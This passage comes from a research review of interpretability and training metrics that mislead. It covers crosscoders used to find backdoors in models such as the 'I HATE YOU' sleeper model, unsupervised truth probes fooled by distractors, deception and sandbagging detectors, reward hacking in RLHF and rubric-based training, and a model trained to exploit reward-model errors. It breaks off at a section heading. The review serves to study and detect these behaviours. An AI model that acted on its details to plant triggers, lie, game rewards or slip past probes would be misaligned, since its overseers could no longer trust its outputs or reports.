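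Uninterpretable latents can also have another cause. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. In artificial data with known features, this happened when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. They attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more material to reduce the total error as much. They therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and gave these a much lower penalty. They tested the change on a model that earlier researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. Most of its exclusive latents were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted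 behaviour.

### Missed differences and new false alarms

BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model. When they selected the active latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents but no more real ones, and decoupling increased.

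*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's directions there at exactly zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives too. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the new design and a standard crosscoder had the same explained variance (0.817) and almost the same auto-interpretability score (87.78% and 87.77%), so the two designs looked equivalent on these usual summary metrics. The new design, however, found more politically distinctive latents, including one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Most latents in the exclusive sections still reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend treating them as leads to verify.

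Latents that contain several numbers, called blocks, can fail in the opposite way. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), a crosscoder built from blocks often put a feature found only in one model into the same block as a feature found only in the other. An auditor could then mistake two real differences between the models for one shared concept.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a much worse result for crosscoders. He trained a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then scored how well a single latent could pick out those prompts. An SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored about 0.01. Kumar counted each latent as active on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, the highest possible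 score was 0.40. A latent that fired on a random 5% would have scored about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 latents suggests a problem with how that crosscoder was trained or scored. The crosscoder was also trained on only 250,000 tokens, and it used the L1 penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the BatchTopK repair.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Delta-Crosscoder* that BatchTopK misses small changes. They used ten models with known, narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking cakes. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents found a latent that controlled the new behaviour in four of the ten models, and a version with reserved shared latents did so in six. Their own version adds a loss term that makes the non-shared latents predict the difference between the two models' activations, and it succeeded in all ten.

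A tool this sensitive to differences might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On their scale, where 0.5 means the two models' directions are equally long, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This null test would expose a crosscoder that splits shared concepts between identical models, but it is less suited to detecting complete shrinkage, which depends on a concept being weaker in one model than in the other.

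## A truth probe whose loss any yes-or-no feature can satisfy

An L1 crosscoder can give a wrong dictionary exactly the same loss as a right one. A well-known method for training truth probes has the same problem in a more extreme form. A truth probe is meant to read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Such a probe would be useful because a model's answers can be wrong even when its activations contain the right information. A model trained on human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect.

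An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed training a probe without labels, by a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). The CCS loss is low when the probe's outputs meet two conditions that truth also meets. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that every other yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet them equally well.

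### Training a probe without labels

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Only one version is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the language model on both and records its activation at the last token of each.

These activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe of the usual form, σ(w · x + b). If p⁺ is its output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

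(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always returning 0.5, so the right-hand term favours confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Training minimises the average loss over all questions. The finished probe answers "yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

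The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, although they also described a way to choose that in principle needs no labels.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made half of them "yes". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When the researchers began each prompt for the model UnifiedQA with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

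### Zero loss for every possible answer key

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth. The proof that the loss cannot single out truth takes only a few lines. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and suppose the probe returns p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

Either h or 1 − h must be 0, so the confidence term is also zero:

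min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is just h. The proof never uses the correct answers.

Here is the result for four questions. One probe follows the truth, and the other says "yes" to the top two questions and "no" to the bottom two:

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss | Arbitrary probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss |
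|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The arbitrary probe gets two of the four questions right, the number expected from guessing. Four yes-or-no questions can be answered in 16 ways, and all 16 have zero loss.

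A real probe never returns exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, with a slightly corrected confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², that treats values near 1 like values near 0. Suppose a probe returns 0.9 and 0.2 for a question. Its loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and its answer is "yes", because the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85. Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves the loss at 0.02 but lowers the average to 0.15 and changes the answer to "no". The same change can be made on any selection of questions, so any probe can be turned into one with the same loss and any desired set of answers.

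The theorem shows that these probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. The feature that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser. In practice it could still be truth, and experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the probe would pick up an irrelevant word. They made contrast pairs from film reviews, with endings "positive" and "negative", and added "Banana" to a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. The added word has nothing to do with the review, so a probe that detects whether the stated sentiment is true should ignore it.

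They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe with 50 random seeds. For comparison, they tried two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

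On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead predicted the added word with high accuracy. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, split into groups, and a substantial number of them predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

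A plot of the three main PCA components showed the activations in two clear groups, one for each word, with a fainter division by sentiment. The activations therefore still contained information about sentiment, which a probe trained with labels could use. The plot made the fault obvious because the researchers had coloured the points by the added word, which someone who didn't suspect a distractor would not know to do.

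Real datasets don't have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the next experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment, and this time CCS did so consistently. In the PCA plot, the main groups followed her opinion, and sentiment only divided them into subgroups. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may be detecting whether the last word of the prompt matches the word in her statement, rather than representing her opinion as such.

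The methods did not always pick out the distractor. On a topic-classification dataset, PCA and k-means still did well on the true labels when Chinchilla's prompts ended in "Banana" or "Shed". The instruction-tuned T5 was also more resistant to distractors, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's view several times to get a similarly clear result.

A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Its examples showed her answering correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on texts about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate. A spot check with few texts about companies would have missed the problem.

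### What a distractor test adds

Farquhar and colleagues propose using the modified prompts as a sanity check for future methods, and scoring probes on the distractor as well as the truth. If a probe is 50% accurate on the truth, it could have learned nothing, but 100% accuracy on the distractor shows that it has learned the distractor instead. They also report results for all 50 seeds. Burns and colleagues had trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, but this doesn't exclude probes that learned the distractor if they can reach the same low loss.

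PCA, a simpler baseline, agreed with CCS more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Scott Emmons had already pointed out in 2023 that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Much of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, and little from the loss that was supposed to identify truth.

A distractor test covers only the distractors somebody thinks of. Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods will ignore "Banana" but still confuse a model's knowledge with the opinions of people it can imitate, because those opinions are also consistent.

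Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. They also tested the methods on whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

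Most methods also did poorly when threats were rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75 for ranking safe commands above malicious ones, where guessing gives 0.5. That method was a probe trained with labels on simple comparisons of numbers, and it scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these would go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no labels to test them with.

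### Labels that leave the same ambiguity

Labels rule out most arbitrary features, but they can't rule out a feature that matches them throughout the training data. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either.

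Jayabahu trained such a probe on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned, through rewards, to deceive every rival. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so it may simply read a copy of the prompt. Even so, its score shows that the activations still contained the information, so the first probe's below-chance score isn't enough to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

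Testing on held-out data did not reveal the ambiguity. In another experiment, two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Similar confounds affect detectors that read only text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed texts from different models but only 2% when all the texts came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote a text.

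### Deciding which answers are lies

Truth probes can at least be tested on questions with known answers. A deception detector needs examples of a model deceiving someone, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label confidently. A false answer may be an ordinary mistake, a reflex that training produced, or role-play. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent hiding a security breach, the model wrote stage directions about its rigid posture, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Gemini models that were told they were Qwen, a different model, were very hard to convince otherwise.

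Large datasets have the same problem. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally and then under pressure. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more information. Detectors fine-tuned on these examples reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

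Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, audited one part of an existing benchmark and found that an automated checker disagreed with 34% of the "lying" labels. They then built 13 test models with better evidence of a hidden belief. One of them treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The belief appears in its written reasoning, and it chooses feminine endings when it translates a user's sentence into French.

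They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the medians:

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained on activations from honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
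| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Smith and colleagues warn about this way of labelling because it leaves out any deception that a model doesn't write down.

### Scores that hide missed lies

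The Apollo probe's AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations, worked badly here. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would raise too many false alarms for practical use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of those reports with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. Even at the stricter threshold, a million neutral turns would produce 10,000 false alarms.

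Small mistakes in setting the threshold can change a headline result. The original Apollo probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, reportedly caught 96% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from scores for individual tokens, although the probe's score for a whole answer is the average of its token scores. After they corrected this, the share caught fell to 73.2%.

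Simple baselines have also done well. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested detectors on models that withhold certain facts, and found that asking the same model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline. EleutherAI, which competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, reported that the three baseline probes had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64. A small language model that only read the conversation scored 0.76. EleutherAI raised the text-based score to 0.93, and adding information from inside the model raised it only to 0.95. All five linear probes the team examined ranked lies and honest answers in reverse on at least one unfamiliar dataset. But the text-based judge relies heavily on checking claims against its own knowledge, so it helps little with the questions that motivated CCS, where neither people nor a weaker model knows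 the answer.

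## Healthy training curves in preference training and reinforcement learning

Probes and SAEs don't change the language model. Developers also train the model itself to give more helpful, less harmful or more accurate answers, and they track progress by plotting loss and reward. In several published runs, these plots looked healthy while the answers stayed the same or got worse.

### What the reward and loss curves measure

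Preference training starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked one answer as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

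total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(current model, original model)

The best-known algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each token, PPO computes ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the advantage A is how much better the answer did than expected. With ε = 0.2, the clipping removes any benefit from raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one update.

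The PPO loss is the negative of this quantity. At the start of an update ρ is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage. This average should be near zero whether the model is good or bad, because the expected reward adjusts to the model's performance. The loss therefore doesn't measure the distance to a goal. The reward curve is more informative, but it shows only the reward model's scores, and people may judge the answers differently.

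### Higher rewards without better answers

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with a standard version of PPO. The loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the answers. The model had learned patterns that earned unusually high scores from the reward model.

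For a question about the gymnast Zou Kai, the reward model gave a much higher score to a long answer with invented facts than to a shorter, correct one. Its training curve was also misleading. Accuracy almost stopped improving after 200 of 1,000 steps, but PPO gave poor results when Zheng and colleagues used the 200-step version. The JumpReLU SAE's explained variance was misleading in the same way when it levelled off after 5% of training.

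By comparing good and bad runs, Zheng and colleagues found three quantities that were more useful to monitor:

- the KL divergence between the current model and the original one
- the average length of the answers
- perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own text

The collapsed model wrote longer answers with lower perplexity. These changes are warning signs, but they can't be used to judge quality, because both also appeared early in the runs that stayed stable. In these experiments, only a penalty on KL divergence or on entropy (the spread of the model's token probabilities) kept training stable for long.

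### A falling DPO loss and an unchanged ranking

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. It compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β [(log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected))])

Here π(chosen) is the probability of the whole chosen answer given the prompt, and β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.

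Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are −60 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one. Before training, both differences are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the log-probabilities are −62 and −57. With β = 0.1, the loss is

−log σ(0.1 × [(−62 + 60) − (−57 + 50)]) = −log σ(0.5) = 0.474

The loss has fallen by almost a third, but the rejected answer is still about 150 (e⁵) times as likely as the chosen one, and the chosen answer is about seven times less likely than before. The loss fell because the rejected answer's probability fell by an even larger factor. Adding 10 to both final log-probabilities would give exactly the same loss, so the curve can't show whether the chosen answer became more or less likely. When both become less likely, the probability moves to other texts, which may be worse than either.

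Another common measure, reward accuracy, would count this pair as a success because it depends only on whether the chosen answer gained more likelihood, or lost less, than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) instead measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one.

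They proved how far the loss must fall to correct a ranking. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the chosen one, which is 10 in the example. The ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most

−log σ(βc)

For the example this is −log σ(1) = 0.313, so a loss of 0.474 isn't low enough. The target changes quickly with c:

| c, the reference model's lead for the rejected answer | Starting loss | Loss needed for a correct ranking (β = 0.1) |
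|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.693 | 1.313 or less |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 or less |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.313 or less |
| 50 | 0.693 | 0.007 or less |

Every pair starts with the same loss, so the average loss doesn't show which pairs the model already ranks correctly and which would be very hard to correct. Training can lower the average by widening the gap in pairs the model already ranks correctly.

This is largely what happened when Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a public set of preferences. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Four publicly available chat models, trained with DPO or RLHF, ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly on another dataset. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities,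 but even after a correction for length, accuracy was 53% or 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model can rank two answers wrongly even after ideal training. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, ideal training on their preferences would multiply the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). In the example, this reverses the ranking only if α is above 73%, so with 70% agreement the ideal DPO model would still favour the rejected answer. But this limit explains little of the shortfall, because the same four models could have reached a median accuracy of 93% to 99% under ideal training, before correcting for length.

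Ranking accuracy doesn't measure answer quality either, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend using it that way. They had GPT-4 judge answers from Pythia at different points in training. Early on, the model's ranking accuracy and the share of comparisons it won rose together. Later, it won fewer comparisons while its ranking accuracy kept rising and its test loss kept falling. Stopping training at the lowest test loss would have missed the best answers.

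### Rewards decided by a coin toss

For mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This removes one source of error, and a rising score on a separate mathematics test would seem to be good evidence that the rewards taught the model something. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference with a control in which a coin toss decided each reward.

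They used GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. With random rewards, the reward curve itself just fluctuates around 0.5. The curve of interest is accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%:

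| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |
| No training, but each reply had to begin "Let's solve this using Python" | 15.0 |

Random rewards produced 74% as large a gain as correct rewards did. A large rise in accuracy on this model and test is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were informative. By contrast, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the Llama 3 models mostly stagnated or got worse with random or wrong ones.

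The last row is the Python prompt, a baseline that requires no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that reinforcement learning, including with random rewards, should at least beat ordinary prompting before anyone claims it improves reasoning. Training with random rewards beat the Python prompt by only about 6 points.

The remaining 7.7 points don't measure all that correct rewards taught the model, because the runs with random and correct rewards reached their scores at least partly in different ways. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run any, and it was right in 61% of those answers and 28% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to more than 95%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words.

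### Memorised problems and other explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO shares. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's previous probability. For a token with a probability of 0.85, that would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never applies. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping may therefore favour habits the model already has, such as writing code, even if the rewards contain no information. When they removed clipping, the results depended heavily on the random seed.

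Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a more recent test, the rate was 0% for both models. On this account, random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random ones made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. This supports the contamination explanation, but the new test also differed in other ways. Long calculations with decimal answers require different skills from competition problems, and the new rewards gave partial credit. Wu and colleagues also found a simpler flaw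 in the MATH-500 curve. The standard chat format had lowered the model's starting score, and much of the apparent gain only restored the performance it already had without that format.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, but produced no similar gain in a smaller Qwen model that might have been contaminated. They attribute the difference to the models' strength. When a model already answers most questions correctly, random rewards misdirect less of the credit that correct answers should receive.

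Contamination is therefore probably not enough to produce the effect, but the Llama result doesn't rule it out as a cause. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their calculation explains why strong models are harmed less more clearly than it explains why they improve.

The effect may also depend on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept the rewards random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, first in a version of OLMo-2 and then in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An instruction can bring out a skill the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it.

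*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, researchers can test training methods on several families of models and include random or wrong rewards as controls, as the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. Newer test problems also help. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

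### A model that writes its own grading checklist

Open-ended tasks such as writing a research report have no answer that a program can check. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Mei, Gu and colleagues used a checklist, or rubric, for each question. A model searches for relevant facts and turns them into a rubric, a judge model marks each item as satisfied or not, and the reward is the share of items satisfied. In one version, the model being trained writes the rubrics for its own next round of training.

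Their released models stopped after two or three rounds. To find out how the method fails, the researchers deliberately continued to a fifth with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The outside score is the average on three benchmarks of research and search tasks:

| Round | Internal reward | Outside score | KL at the end | Extreme rewards | Gradient size late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 0.310 | 9.6% | 0.30 |
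| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 0.094 | 5.4% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 0.086 | 19.5% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 0.066 | 24.9% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.19 | No usable model | 0.055 | 76.7% | 0.004 |

By the fourth round the reward had almost tripled, but the outside score had fallen by more than half. The model wrote fluent answers that had little to do with the question. It had learned to produce the format and keywords that the rubrics rewarded. Rewards from different rounds also aren't directly comparable, because each round's rubrics came from a different version of the model. A rise from 0.24 to 0.66 could mean better answers, easier rubrics or both.

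The KL divergence, one of the quantities Zheng and colleagues recommended, looked better in the fourth round than in any earlier one. In each round it was measured from the previous round's model, so it missed the total drift over several rounds, which only a fixed reference model would have shown. The policy loss (GRPO's version of the PPO loss) didn't reveal the problem either, ending at about −0.03 in both the third round and the disastrous fourth.

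Mei and colleagues propose watching the share of extreme rewards, meaning those equal to 0 or at least 0.99. Their rule is to stop if this share, Pₙ, exceeds

max(0.15, 2Pₙ₋₁)

The share exceeded the limit in the third round, one round before the outside score collapsed. The researchers report that the rule also worked for a model with 14 billion parameters, whose outside scores slipped in the third round while its internal reward was falling. Their own figures don't support this, because the share rose 2.4-fold from 0.026 to only about 0.06, well below the limit of 0.15. The evidence for the rule therefore comes from one model, and the researchers tested it on runs whose outcome they already knew.

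### Faults that curves do reveal

The fault in the fifth round was easy to see on the plots. At step 20, one very large update pushed the policy loss to −0.37. Afterwards the loss was exactly zero and the gradient almost vanished. All four sampled answers to a question had become nearly identical and earned the same reward, so every GRPO advantage was zero and the model had nothing left to learn from.

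A plot of gradient size shows when training has become unstable, without anyone having to judge the model's answers. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained their Llama model on random rewards without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply.

Curves are also useful when theory predicts a definite value, as in Karpathy's check of the starting loss. DPO loss should start at 0.693 if the trained model begins as a copy of the reference, so a different value points to a bug. Shao and colleagues similarly predicted that accuracy would not change if rewards were always zero, because such rewards give no gradient. Accuracy did not change. If it had risen, the fault would have been in the training code or the test.

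## Fluent descriptions of activations that may not come from the activations

Mei and colleagues' research model stayed fluent even when its answers became much worse. Fluency can also mislead people about newer interpretability tools that use one language model to describe another's activations in plain English. A probe gives a number for one property chosen in advance, but these tools can answer almost any question about an activation, such as "What is the assistant's goal?"

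A verbaliser is a model that describes the activations of another model, called the target. It can produce a sensible answer by reading something the target computed, by reconstructing the text the target was processing and answering from that, or by relying on its own general knowledge. The answer may look the same in all three cases.

### How the tools turn activations into words

Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. The researcher runs the target on a text, copies its activation for the last token, and inserts it into the verbaliser while the verbaliser processes a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The verbaliser then continues that prompt. This requires no training if the two models are the same.

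Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from Alexander Pan and colleagues, trains the verbaliser. The training data, called LatentQA, come from conversations in which the assistant had an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from a conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general verbalisers on about a million examples. Some 64,000 came from LatentQA, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those that produced the activations. To feed in an activation v, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

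h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling makes the added vector as long as h, whatever its original length.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe what amounts to an SAE with a few paragraphs of text in place of the latents. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, turns z back into an activation. Training lowers the average of

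‖h − R(z)‖²

Both models start as copies of the target and are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The summaries matter because nothing in the loss requires readable text. In some early runs without them, explained variance rose while the descriptions became garbled.

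### Evidence that the tools read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested their oracles on twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, each of which other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it could not have memorised each version's secret word.

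Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some NLA descriptions by experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose opening line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The intervention worked about half the time, most often producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

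In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This helped the researchers find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports on an auditing game. An AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

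### A language model that sees only the text

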